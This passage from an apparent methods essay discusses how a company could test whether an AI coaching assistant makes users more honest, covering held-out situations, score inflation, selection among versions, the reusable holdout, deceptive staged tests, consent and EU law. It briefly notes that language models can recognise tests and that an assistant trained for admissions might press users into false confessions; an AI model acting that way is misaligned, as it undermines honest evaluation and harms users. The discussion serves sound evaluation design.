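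Circumstances also affect how people behave. Couples dealing with breast cancer offered help or support in about 21% of their clips, compared with 12% for the adults in the meditation trial. Coders often disagreed about this behaviour, but people plausibly help more when someone at home is ill. Bollich and colleagues acknowledge that a person may behave consistently because she keeps meeting the same situations. If coaching gave someone the confidence to leave a hostile workplace, he might blame others less simply because he had fewer quarrels.

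A clip is also too short to show whether an apology was deserved or only a reflex. Bollich and colleagues say the recorder cannot detect silent acts such as cheating, or establish anyone's motives. Some of their categories are doubtful measures of morality, since sarcasm between friends can be affectionate and pessimism about a treatment may be honest.

### Acts that leave no record

Any record covers only some of a person's conduct. The moral meaning of a purchase depends on what the buyer did instead. In the campus data, a larger purchase without meat might be a vegetarian meal or several bottles of water. Some students may have replaced a meat dish with crisps and chocolate, and the record would show the same improvement as if they had switched to a vegetarian meal.

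Researchers can avoid this ambiguity with a game in which people divide real money with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. Everyone faces the same choice, and a computer records it. But in 2019 the economists Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez found that several such games poorly predicted how the same people behaved in field situations, or said they had behaved in the past. A person may share $10 generously in a laboratory and still let a colleague take the blame for a missed deadline. The invented company could use a game as an extra check, but it should not replace evidence of conduct at work.

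Admissions of fault are particularly hard to find in existing records. Ruth told her colleague and their manager that the missed deadline was her fault, but there is no record of that conversation unless one of them wrote it down. A record of admissions alone could also mislead, because a person who makes more mistakes has more to admit.

Suppose the invented company finds an employer whose warehouse staff can log any goods they damage. A separate stocktake later counts all the damaged goods, logged or not. The employer randomly assigns some teams to the assistant and others to a placebo version.

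| Per month | Damaged items found | Items logged | Share logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo teams | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Coached teams, if more honest | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Coached teams, if more careless | 120 | 36 | 30% |

The number of logged items rises from 30 to 36 in both coached cases, but staff become more likely to report damage only in the first. The company can tell the cases apart because the stocktake counts the occasions for honesty as well as the honest acts. Few virtues have such a count. The project led by Tay plans to use phone data and videos, and would face the same problem with any virtue whose missed occasions leave no record.

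### Changing the record without changing the person

People can improve a record by moving their bad conduct elsewhere. A student could avoid meat on campus and eat more of it at home. Suppose recorded purchases make up 40% of her meals. The change in her whole diet is then

total change = 0.4 × change on campus + 0.6 × change elsewhere

A fall of 7 points on campus lowers her total by 2.8 points if nothing else changes, but a rise of about 4.7 points elsewhere would cancel this. Jalil and colleagues partly checked for this by counting meals. Students who heard the talk bought an average of 443 recorded meals each afterwards, compared with 415 in the other group, so they were not avoiding the dining halls. The meal counts don't include what they ate when they went out.

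In the hypothetical warehouse, a worker who knows about the log can report every scuffed box but throw an expensive broken item into a skip before the stocktake. He can also report damage reliably and still blame colleagues for late deliveries, which nobody records. He has more reason to put on good behaviour than the students in the meat trials had, because his employer both provides the assistant and reads the log. The record will be harder to game if the assistant's provider has no visible connection to whoever keeps the record.

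An assistant can also change the record by itself. Unlike the philosophy class, which could not buy lunch for its students, a modern assistant may be able to send messages, fill in forms and buy things for its users. If the invented assistant asks "Did you damage anything today?" at the end of each shift, more staff will use the log. If it writes the entry from something a worker mentioned in conversation, the damage is recorded unless the worker objects. The report is just as useful to the employer, but the worker may be no more inclined to report damage than before.

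As with a delayed outcome, the company could switch this help off for both groups and keep counting. If coached teams log 36% of damaged items with reminders and 31% without them, while placebo teams stay at 30%, the gap between the groups shrinks from 6 points to 1. Marking which entries the assistant wrote would also be useful but not enough, because a worker can type an entry himself and still be following a prompt that appeared a minute earlier.

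Access to purchases, location, messages and work logs would also make selective reporting easier, because the company would have many more outcomes to choose from. Schwitzgebel and colleagues reduced this risk by planning two analyses, one of all purchases and one of only the larger ones. Meat purchases fell in both. For the follow-up, they published their main tests in advance.

### How much more the records reveal

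A purchase trial needs only the number of meals with and without meat, but the records contain far more. The card data listed what each student bought, where, and when, to the second. In the Occidental trial, the average student left records of 485 meals. Such records could show when someone was on campus, and perhaps whether they were fasting for Ramadan. Purchases from an ordinary shop could also reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

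Schwitzgebel and colleagues discuss this problem. They used codes in place of names, and argue that people do not expect much privacy when buying food, since the cashier and passers-by can see it. That is reasonable for one lunch, but no cashier sees a term's worth of lunches together. The researchers also decided not to tell the students afterwards, partly because telling them would have prevented follow-up studies. The secrecy made the measure hard to game, but it also left the students no opportunity to object.

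Sound recordings are even more intrusive, because they also capture people who never joined the study. A clip of a user apologising to her husband may include him explaining why he is angry, or their child crying in the next room. Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, note that the device may invade privacy, change how people behave and put off some potential volunteers more than other research methods do. In earlier studies, most wearers complied and did not find it very obtrusive, but they had agreed to wear it. A man who comes to the invented assistant because he keeps shouting at his family may be especially unwilling to have a weekend at home recorded, and his family may have even more reason to refuse.

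## Situations the assistant never coached, and outcomes kept out of training

The log in the invented warehouse could show that coached staff report more of the goods they damage, but not whether they are more honest with customers or at home. Moral growth has to hold across situations, so a company can test for it with held-out contexts, which are kinds of situation that the assistant neither coaches nor scores and that the company uses only for evaluation. The company also has to keep some outcomes from its developers. If they use an outcome to choose between versions of the assistant, they will end up with a version that raises that outcome, whether or not its users have grown.

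### Choosing what to hold out

The invented company starts by listing 12 situations in which people can be honest or dishonest about something that has gone wrong. These might include missed deadlines, errors in shared work, broken promises, damage to borrowed things, and a shop's mistakes in the customer's favour. The company picks eight at random for the assistant to coach and keeps the other four for evaluation.

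The situations to hold out should be drawn at random, because developers who chose them would be tempted to pick those where coaching was most likely to look good. A random draw does not help much, though, if the list of situations contains near-duplicates. Admitting a missed deadline to a colleague is almost the same as admitting it to a client, so a company that coached one and held out the other would probably find that the lesson carried over. An outside body should therefore write the list as well as make the draw.

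The assistant also has to avoid coaching users on the held-out situations, even when users bring them up. If a woman asks whether to go back to a shop that gave her too much change, the assistant could note the event, as the placebo does, and say that it can't advise on this subject. That is poor service, and in serious matters the company should let the assistant help. The company should then report how often the assistant did so and keep those users in the analysis. The assistant can still give general advice such as "tell people before they find out". The company hopes that users will apply this advice to situations like the one in the shop on their own.

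### How much carries over

In the receipts test, the staged mistake in the invented example, 35% of coached users and 30% of placebo users owned up without knowing it was a test. Suppose the company also arranges for a shop to undercharge users by a few dollars. The assistant has coached them on disputes at work but never on shops. The error is pointed out by 43% of coached users and 40% of placebo users, so

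share that transfers = effect in the held-out context ÷ effect in the coached context = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

This figure is very uncertain. Detecting the 3-point effect takes about 4,240 people per group by the sample-size formula used earlier, compared with 1,380 for the 5-point effect. Even if the company ran each test on separate groups of 4,240, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the effect that transfers would run from under 20% to about 125%. The company could conclude that some of the effect transfers, but not whether that is a small part or all of it.

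The shop may also be a place where any coaching has little effect. The company could test this by giving another random group coaching about shops but not about work. If that raises honesty in the shop by only 4 points, the original 3-point gain is 75% of what direct coaching achieves there.

The held-out context should also match the company's claim. A shop's mistake is not the user's own, so it tests only indirectly whether people admit their failings. Damage to a borrowed car would test that more directly. But to claim that its users are more honest in general, the company needs tests like the shop's mistake.

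### Hartshorne and May's studies of children

An early study suggests that honesty in one situation may be a poor guide to honesty in another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. In one test, they secretly copied the children's answers to a written exam, then handed back the papers with an answer key and let the children mark their own work. The researchers then compared the two copies to see which answers had been changed. Children also had chances to exaggerate their athletic results, peek during party games, or keep a coin from a puzzle box.

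The average correlation between different tests was only about 0.2, but behaviour within one kind of test was much steadier. Copying from an answer key correlated at about 0.8 with copying from the key to a similar exam six months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations, not a single trait.

People still disagree about what this means for character. The psychologist Walter Mischel, and later the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, used such findings to argue that broad traits explain much less of people's conduct than we usually suppose. But the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed some of the data in 1963 and found signs of a modest general tendency towards honesty. Others pointed out that a single test is a noisy measure. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten tests that correlate with one another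 at 0.2 has a reliability of 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71, so a child's average over ten tests predicts her average over ten others fairly well.

Both sides can accept these numbers. They disagree mainly about how consistent a person has to be before we call her honest. A modest tendency counts as a trait on Fleeson's account, but falls far short of virtue as VanderWeele defines it.

The correlations do not establish how far coaching will transfer, because they come from children whom the researchers had not trained. Coaching could raise honesty by 3 points in every context even if people who are honest at work were no more honest than others in shops. Still, if honesty consists largely of separate habits, a company that trains one has little reason to assume that the others will improve, so it should test several held-out contexts.

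The same situation may also affect people differently. In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, Markowitz and Levine (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain in conditions that either encouraged or discouraged it. They argue that the effects of personality and situation may not simply add together. If that is true of coaching, an average transfer of 60% could come from a mix of users who became more honest everywhere and users who changed only at work.

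### When schools teach to one test

Schools provide the closest precedent for comparing coached and uncoached performance. In the 1990s, students in Texas had to pass a state test called the TAAS to graduate, and the results affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own students. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's questions were very similar.

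Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the TAAS with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no such consequences. The NAEP was an audit test, a separate measure of similar skills that schools had little reason to prepare for. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the NAEP.

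About a third of the gain therefore appeared on the audit test, and even that overstates what Texas achieved, because scores were rising across the country. Only white fourth-graders in Texas gained more than their counterparts nationally, by 0.08 standard deviations. In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the NAEP over four years, well above the national increase, though their TAAS gains were much larger.

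Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. Students who did well on the TAAS tended to do well on the other tests, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. But a school's average TAAS score barely predicted its averages on the other tests (−0.07 to 0.21), even though those averages correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88). The schools were not representative of Texas, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion from them. The same problem could affect the invented company, where each version of the assistant is rather like a school. If some versions drill their users harder than others, the in-product score might rank the users of one version sensibly but be useless for comparing versions.

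Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that the paper came out two weeks before a presidential election and seemed to contradict another RAND team, which had celebrated the state's NAEP gains. Klein and colleagues reply that the other team had asked a different question, comparing states after adjusting for differences between their students. Texas could do well in that comparison and still have a state test that exaggerated its progress.

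A gap between two tests can also have innocent causes. The tests may cover different material, and students may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. Klein and colleagues expect any lack of effort on the NAEP to be fairly constant from year to year, so it should not distort the gains much.

### Audit questions inside the test

A separate audit test is often unavailable or uses a different scale. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) therefore propose placing audit questions inside the main test. They begin by separating what a score responds to from what people want to conclude from it. The weight of any skill in the score is

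λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

where ζ is the score, πᵢ is performance on skill i, and λᵢ is how much the score changes when that performance changes slightly. The skill also has a second weight, its importance to the conclusion. In the invented in-product score, an admission typed to the assistant has a large λ. Honesty in a shop has a λ of zero, although it matters a great deal to a claim about honesty.

Teachers can exploit such differences in two ways. They can spend more time on topics the test covers and less on the rest, which Koretz and Béguin call reallocation. Students do learn the tested topics, but the total score exaggerates their grasp of the subject. Teachers can also drill students in incidental features of the questions. Exam questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who memorises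 these can get the marks without understanding the theorem.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, suggest that a question that allows a calculator and has an answer that is not a whole number would catch this. They tried audit questions in New York, where eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test in three years as on NAEP in the four years spanning that period.

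Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones, so a gap between the two proves little by itself. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap was larger where teachers had most reason to drill, such as among students who had just missed the proficiency mark the year before. It was larger in many of their trials, but a number of others found no such difference. Some trials had only a few audit questions per student, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The invented company could similarly check whether the gap between coached and held-out situations is larger among users who are close to earning a badge.

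### Performance or narrow learning

If coaching has no effect in the shop, the users may have been performing all along or may have learned something real but narrow. For example, one user may own up to mistakes at work because she thinks her colleagues deserve it, but may never have considered that the same reasoning applies to a shop. Another may have learned to answer a certain kind of message with a certain kind of confession. An unannounced test makes deliberate performance less likely, but it does not rule out a trained response to a familiar cue.

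Koretz and Béguin describe two kinds of audit question that could tell these users apart. One covers a topic the main test omits, as the shop does here. The other keeps the topic but changes incidental features of the question. To do this, the invented company could stage another mistake at work, without a smudged receipt or a message asking what happened. For example, a user might discover, before anyone else notices, that she has sent a colleague the wrong timetable.

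| Possible effect of coaching | Work mistake, familiar form | Work mistake, new form | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained response to a cue | 5 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Narrow learning | 5 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| Broad change | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Result in the invented example | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points |

On these figures, most of the effect remains when the form changes, so the weaker result in the shop looks more like incomplete learning than behaviour put on for the measure. Narrow learning falls short of moral growth as defined here, but it still helps the colleague who would otherwise have been blamed. The company could honestly say that its users own up more often at work.

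### The best of twenty versions

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) warns that evidence of a test's validity gathered in low-stakes use is inadequate once people use the test for accountability. A held-out outcome has the same weakness. Once developers use it to decide which version to release, it becomes a target and Goodhart's law applies, even if they never put it in the reward function.

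Part of the problem is chance. Suppose the invented company tests 20 versions of its assistant, none of which has any effect. Each version has its own placebo group, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. Some estimates will come out above zero and some below. The probability that all 20 fall below x points is

P = Φ(x)²⁰

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single estimate does. From this formula, the highest of the 20 averages about 1.9 points. The chance that at least one version looks significantly better than its placebo is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

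A standard error of 1 point would require about 5,000 people in each group. With 1,250 per group, the standard error would be 2 points, and the best of the 20 useless versions would appear to have a benefit of 3.7 points.

If the versions do differ, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than it appears. Suppose their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the standard error is still 1 point. Then, on average, only 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 20% of the winner's apparent lead is real. It would look about 2.1 points better than the average version but actually be about 0.4 points better.

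A version of the assistant can also raise the measured outcome without making users more honest in general. For example, users might do better in the receipts test after the assistant has rehearsed conversations about paperwork with them. Testing the same version on new people would confirm this effect, because it is real, but only a different measure would show how little else had changed.

### New people and new measures

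To correct for chance, the company can choose the best version using one set of people and then estimate its effect in a fresh sample. In the example with 20 useless versions, the winner's expected estimate falls from 1.9 points to zero. The company should announce only the estimate from the fresh sample.

Preregistration makes it harder to hide the selection. Before the trial, the company publicly records how many versions it will test, which outcome decides the winner and what will count as success. It can also require stronger evidence when it tests many versions. For example, dividing the usual 5% error rate among 20 versions raises the lead a version needs from about 2 points to about 3. These rules work only if the company registers every trial, because otherwise it can run several and publish only the one that succeeds.

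Once developers learn too much about a measure, they need a new one. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets of audit questions at the start, establishing how difficult they are, and then alternating them. The sets must differ in incidental ways, or drilling for one will help with the next. But test designers may not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. They can write better questions later, but by then drilling may already have distorted the scores they would use as a baseline. The invented company can add scenes later because its placebo users provide a baseline for each new one. It can retire each scene once the developers have seen the results.

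The outside evaluator who designs the hidden scenes can also withhold the detailed results and tell the developers only whether a version passed. The evaluator's fee should not depend on whether it passed. Current language models can sometimes recognise tests, so the assistant should not be able to tell which users are in the study.

### The reusable holdout

Fresh samples are expensive, so developers are tempted to consult the same held-back data repeatedly. In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a method that makes this safer. Suppose the invented company has conversations and hidden-test results for 4,000 past users and wants a formula that predicts from the conversations who will own up. It gives half the records to its developers and the other half to an outside evaluator. Each time the developers propose a formula, the evaluator follows these steps:

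1. Calculate how often the formula is right in the developers' half and in the held-back half.
2. Compare the gap between the two figures with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, after adding some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, report the developers' own figure back to them.
4. If it is above, report the held-back figure with a little noise added, and count this as one use of a limited budget.
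5. When the budget runs out, stop answering and collect new data.

If a formula is right for 62% of users in the developers' half and 61% in the other half, the developers would normally get the answer "62%" and learn only that the two halves roughly agree. If it is right for 71% and 60%, they would get an answer near 60% and learn that the formula fits peculiarities of their own data.

The noise limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers, so the developers cannot gradually fit their formula to the 2,000 people in the held-back half. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics that reveals very little about any individual. They demonstrated the method on data with random labels, which no formula could predict correctly more than half the time. Reusing an ordinary holdout made a formula look more than 60% accurate, while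 their method kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

Developers can use stored records to check whether a formula predicts what past users did, but not to find out what those users would have done with a new version of the assistant, so each new version still needs a trial. The formula may also stop predicting what users do once developers train the assistant on it, as can happen with surrogate outcomes.

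### Flourishing as a success criterion

Some researchers want AI developers to use measures of human well-being much more directly. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, a preprint from August 2026, propose judging AI systems by their return on flourishing, which is the change in flourishing divided by the resources invested. They also propose building flourishing into what an AI system maximises:

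R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are their weights.

They have a good reason, since rewarding engagement alone can harm users. But if F goes into the objective, it can no longer serve as independent evidence that the system works. Ruan and colleagues recognise part of this danger, saying that their measure is not a ready-made reward function and needs independent validation. They would scale up a system only under five conditions. Flourishing must improve relative to what would have happened otherwise, no important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold up under other measures and assumptions, and the system must do at least as well as feasible alternatives.

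None of the five conditions requires keeping a measure out of the objective. Checking the result against other measures comes closest, but it protects less if developers can see those measures while still making changes. In the researchers' illustrative pilot, a firm whose AI system harms workers' well-being redesigns the system and tests it again against the same baseline and comparison groups. One redesign does little to weaken the test, but a firm that kept redesigning until it passed would be choosing the best of many versions, and should confirm that version's result in parts of the business that had not taken part.

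The framework would also provide little evidence of honesty. Its six dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Moral agency appears only as a self-rating under the spiritual dimension.

Laukkonen and colleagues also want flourishing to be a technical target, but they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. A company could partly follow both proposals by training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation. The invented company might reward its assistant for well-reasoned advice and use the unannounced tests only for evaluation.

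### Leaks, repeated results and access to data

Held-out measures work only while developers and users do not know what they are. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting analysis of school testing, blames inflated scores on lax security rather than high stakes. The Texas comparison cannot settle this, because the TAAS had high stakes and also gave teachers plenty of chances to learn what was on it. In either case, the company should keep its scenes secret. If a participant posts about the undercharging shop online, the post could end up in the next model's training data, and the assistant might start giving advice about shops without anyone intending it.

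Developers can also learn from pass-or-fail results. One result gives them almost no information, but 20 can distinguish between about a million possibilities. A team that submits small variations every week and keeps the ones that pass is slowly training its assistant on the evaluator's scenes. The evaluator can limit this by allowing only a few submissions per scene and reporting results in batches.

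An outside evaluator also needs access to sensitive data. To confirm that the assistant never coached people about shops, someone has to search the conversations for every mention of a shop, which may reveal debts, thefts and quarrels about money. The company could run the search under the evaluator's supervision, while the evaluator alone holds the test results. But someone from outside would still have to read a sample of conversations to check that the search had worked, and the users had not agreed to share them with an auditor.

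## Privacy and consent

Several strangers might learn about users' private lives in a trial of a virtue-promoting assistant, including an auditor who reads their conversations. The table shows what each design exposes, using the invented company's timings where the period depends on the trial.

| Design | What the company collects | About whom | How long it stays linked to a name | Who else is exposed |
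|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Accounts of recent conflicts | Users and people who go without the assistant | Three months, until the outcome is in | Partners and colleagues in those accounts |
| Delayed outcome | Contact details and a later account | Former users of both versions | Six months, including three after access ends | The same partners and colleagues |
| Unannounced test | One act, recorded in secret | Former users of both versions | Until the count is complete and nobody can withdraw their data | Anyone drawn into the scene by accident |
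| Informant ratings | Opinions of the user's conduct | Users and their informants | Six months, from the first rating to the last | The informants, and people they mention |
| Outside records | Purchases, work logs or sound clips | Users and a comparison group | As long as new records are matched, over two years in the Occidental trial | Family, colleagues and anyone within earshot |
| Held-out contexts | More test results, and a search of the conversations | Users of both versions | Until the auditor has finished checking | People the users talked about |

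Assigning people to groups at random reveals almost nothing about them. The intrusion comes from measuring outcomes, and the measures that are hardest to game tend to be the most intrusive. Hidden tests and purchase records are hard to game because they record what people do when they aren't trying to impress anyone, which also makes them intrusive. The in-product score uses only what users chose to type, so it intrudes less but is the easiest to game.

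The company can intrude less on users' privacy if it claims less about them. It needs only a survey to say that users feel more willing to admit mistakes, but it needs hidden tests or outside records to say that they behave better when nobody is watching.

### Agreeing to a test without knowing when

If the invented company warns users at sign-up that it may test them during the following year and asks them to agree, it is asking for general consent. Users agree to a kind of test before the company has described the specific test.

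Consent to staged tests means more if the company commits to limits in advance. It could promise not to stage anything involving health or family, not to let a test cost anyone more than $20, and to have an independent committee approve each test. Users should also be able to refuse the tests and keep the assistant. Those who refuse would be missing from the results, so the company could claim an effect only for people willing to be tested.

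General consent also becomes less meaningful as users forget they gave it. Eight months after signing up, most will probably have forgotten the clause, which helps keep the test hidden. Reminding them would renew their consent, but it would also make them suspect again that they are being tested.

A staged mistake goes further than secrecy, because the company tells the user something false. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) proposes a way to ask permission for this, called authorised deception. Researchers warn people before they enrol that part of the study's description is misleading, but don't say which part. The warning could make participants suspicious and spoil the data, but Miller and colleagues reply that the little evidence available suggests this doesn't necessarily happen.

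In *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, Martin and Katz (2010) tested the idea with 40 adults recruited around a Canadian university. They said they were testing a new painkilling cream, which was really a moisturiser. They applied heat to each person's arm and secretly turned it down where they had put the supposed painkiller, so that the cream seemed to work. They then applied the same heat to that patch and to one with an ordinary cream, and compared how much each hurt. Half the participants had read and heard a warning that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study".

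On an 11-point pain scale, the fake painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points among people who got the warning and 1.40 among the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. Nobody in either group refused to take part after reading the consent form, and nobody withdrew their data after learning the truth. Of the 20 people who had been warned, 19 said they preferred being warned, although six of them had no strong preference.

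The trial had only 20 people in each group, too few to rule out a large effect of the warning. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 1.6 points less pain relief with the warning, which would eliminate the placebo effect, to 0.9 points more.

The result may also not carry over to tests of honesty. Of the people who got the warning, 85% wondered which part of the study was false. People may still feel less pain from a cream they have doubts about, but a user who suspects that a smudged receipt is a test can decide to own up because of it. The company would therefore have to measure how the warning affects its own tests.

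Warnings may also harm participants. Blease (2015) objects in *Authorized Concealment and Authorized Deception* that well-meant secrets are likely to cause nocebo effects, in which people feel worse because they expect something bad. Six of the 20 people whom Martin and Katz warned said the warning had made them anxious, though the warned group's mood did not differ significantly from the other group's. These participants learned the truth at the end of the session, whereas a user of the invented assistant might wait a year.

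### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing means explaining a deception to the people who took part. Lim and colleagues could wait to debrief participants until their meditation study had ended. Testing of a commercial product has no natural end, because the company will always have another version to test. The company should therefore set a debriefing date before each test begins, and stop using the staged scene on that date.

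Researchers who deceive people often let them withdraw their data at the debriefing. This gives participants back some control, but it can bias a test of honesty, since people who behaved badly have more reason to withdraw. In the receipts test, 35% of coached users and 30% of placebo users owned up. Suppose a fifth of the coached users who kept quiet are ashamed enough to withdraw, and no placebo users do. The share of coached users who owned up then becomes

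35 ÷ (35 + 0.8 × 65) = 40%

The apparent effect of coaching doubles from 5 points to 10, although nobody behaved differently. The company should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group and how much their absence could have changed the result.

Deleting names early conflicts with letting people withdraw their results. Once the company holds only a count, it can't tell which result to remove. A reasonable compromise is for an outside body to keep the names for a short, announced period after the debriefing, perhaps 30 days, and then destroy them.

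### People who never agreed

Ruth can consent to telling the company about the missed deadline, but not on behalf of the colleague she let down. The company could avoid collecting details about him by asking her only whether she told the person affected, and recording a yes or no. But it could not then check whether she owed him an apology, so it could no longer tell whether she was being honest or apologising by reflex.

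With sound sampling, the person wearing the recorder can tell others about it and delete clips before handing them over, but she will not always know who was nearby. Staged tests can also harm people outside the study. If a shop undercharges users on purpose and the cashier doesn't know why, her manager may blame her for the missing money. The cashier needs to know about the test and agree to it, even though the company isn't measuring her.

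### Research ethics and terms of service

A university researcher who wanted to run the receipts test would normally need approval from an ethics committee outside the research team. Under the Common Rule, the main US federal rules, a committee can approve a study with incomplete consent only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the missing consent does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain the study to participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

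Terms of service are a contract that the company writes in its own interest, and the user usually has to accept all of them to get the product. They tend to describe broad purposes instead of particular studies, and they don't have to provide for a committee, a debriefing or a way to withdraw data. The Common Rule mostly covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that experiments on its own customers with its own money usually isn't covered.

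In a week-long experiment on emotions in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in the feeds of about 689,000 users. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had collected the data. The journal that published the results later printed a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

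AI companies also rely on broad permissions. When Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use its coding assistant, the conversations came from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Under its terms for interviews conducted by an AI, Anthropic may analyse a person's answers from several studies together to see how their views change. Neither arrangement involved deceiving anyone, so a company that stages tests of its users' honesty is asking for much more, and should get consent on a separate form that people can decline.

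### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), would apply if the invented company offered its assistant to people in the EU. Article 9 allows companies to process "special categories" of data only under listed conditions, such as explicit consent. These categories include data that reveal a person's religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sex life.

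Moral character isn't one of the special categories of data, so a record that someone let a colleague take the blame is ordinary personal data, though it may embarrass him more than a record of his religion would. But conversations about right and wrong will often contain special-category data as well. A user may explain an apology by mentioning her faith or an affair. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be protected even if it reveals such facts only indirectly, as meal records might reveal religion. The company should therefore assume that it needs explicit consent.

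The in-product score is also a form of profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Profiling is legal in itself, but the regulation restricts decisions based solely on it when they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

The duty to inform people is harder to combine with hidden tests. Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that a company collects from the person and requires the company to state its purposes at the time. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a shop's purchase records, and has an exception where informing people would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. Article 13 has no such exception, and European regulators' guidance treats observing someone as collecting data from them. Running a receipts test without any notice would therefore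 be legally risky. A general notice at sign-up would help, and a GDPR recital accepts consent to an area of scientific research before its exact purposes are known. It is less clear whether testing a commercial product counts as scientific research.

Article 15 gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. A user who makes a request while the company still holds her test result under her name could learn that the typing job was a test. If 1% of the 2,760 people in the receipts trial did this, about 28 would find out, and any of them could post it online. National law can limit this right where it would seriously impair scientific research, but the company can't count on that exemption. This is another reason to run each scene within a few days and debrief people soon afterwards. Once the company holds only totals, it has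 no individual result to disclose.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so the details may have changed. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the proposed changes in its copy of the text, *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025).

### Could the AI Act's bans apply?

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how the Commission interprets these bans. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* quotes an official saying the guidelines are not legally binding.

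The ban on manipulation applies to an AI system on the market or in use only if it meets three conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

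The receipts test would probably not meet all of these conditions. If a person plays the coordinator, no AI system is deceiving anyone. If a chatbot plays the part, the test resembles an example the Commission considers acceptable, in which AI sends staff fake phishing messages to train them. The staff don't know the messages are fake, but the deception is temporary and does no significant harm. A scene that led someone to resign over an invented mistake would be much harder to defend.

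The coaching may carry more legal risk than the test. The Commission says the ban can cover unintended manipulation, including techniques a model learns through reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant trained to produce admissions might press a user into confessing to something serious she didn't do. If she lost her job as a result, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the ban applied.

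The Act's ban on social scoring covers evaluating people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or personality, but only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour. The invented in-product score evaluates people in this way, but comparing coached users with placebo users does not lead to such treatment. If the company sold individual scores to landlords, who then turned people away, it would probably fall under the ban. The European Commission says that the ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

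### Answers with deliberate errors

A company can also make its data less revealing, for example by having random errors added to each person's answer before the answer reaches the company. The company then can't rely on any single answer, but it can still estimate the average. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a version of this, called randomised response, in 1965.

In the invented example, the follow-up form includes the question "Did you admit your latest mistake to the person it affected?" The user's phone flips a virtual coin. If the coin lands heads, the phone sends her actual answer. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The company therefore receives her actual answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the opposite with probability 1/4.

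Local differential privacy is a formal standard for this kind of protection. A method meets it, with privacy parameter ε, if for every possible report r and every pair of true answers a and b,

P(r given a) ≤ e^ε × P(r given b)

The smaller ε is, the less a report reveals. Here a "yes" is three times as likely from someone who owned up as from someone who didn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. "Local" means that the errors are added before the person sends her answer, so she doesn't have to trust the company with the truth.

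This protection has limits. If 45% of users own up, the company would put the chance that a particular user kept quiet at 55% before her phone reports, and at 79% after it reports "no". That is a strong hint, but she can still truthfully say that the phone may have sent the wrong answer.

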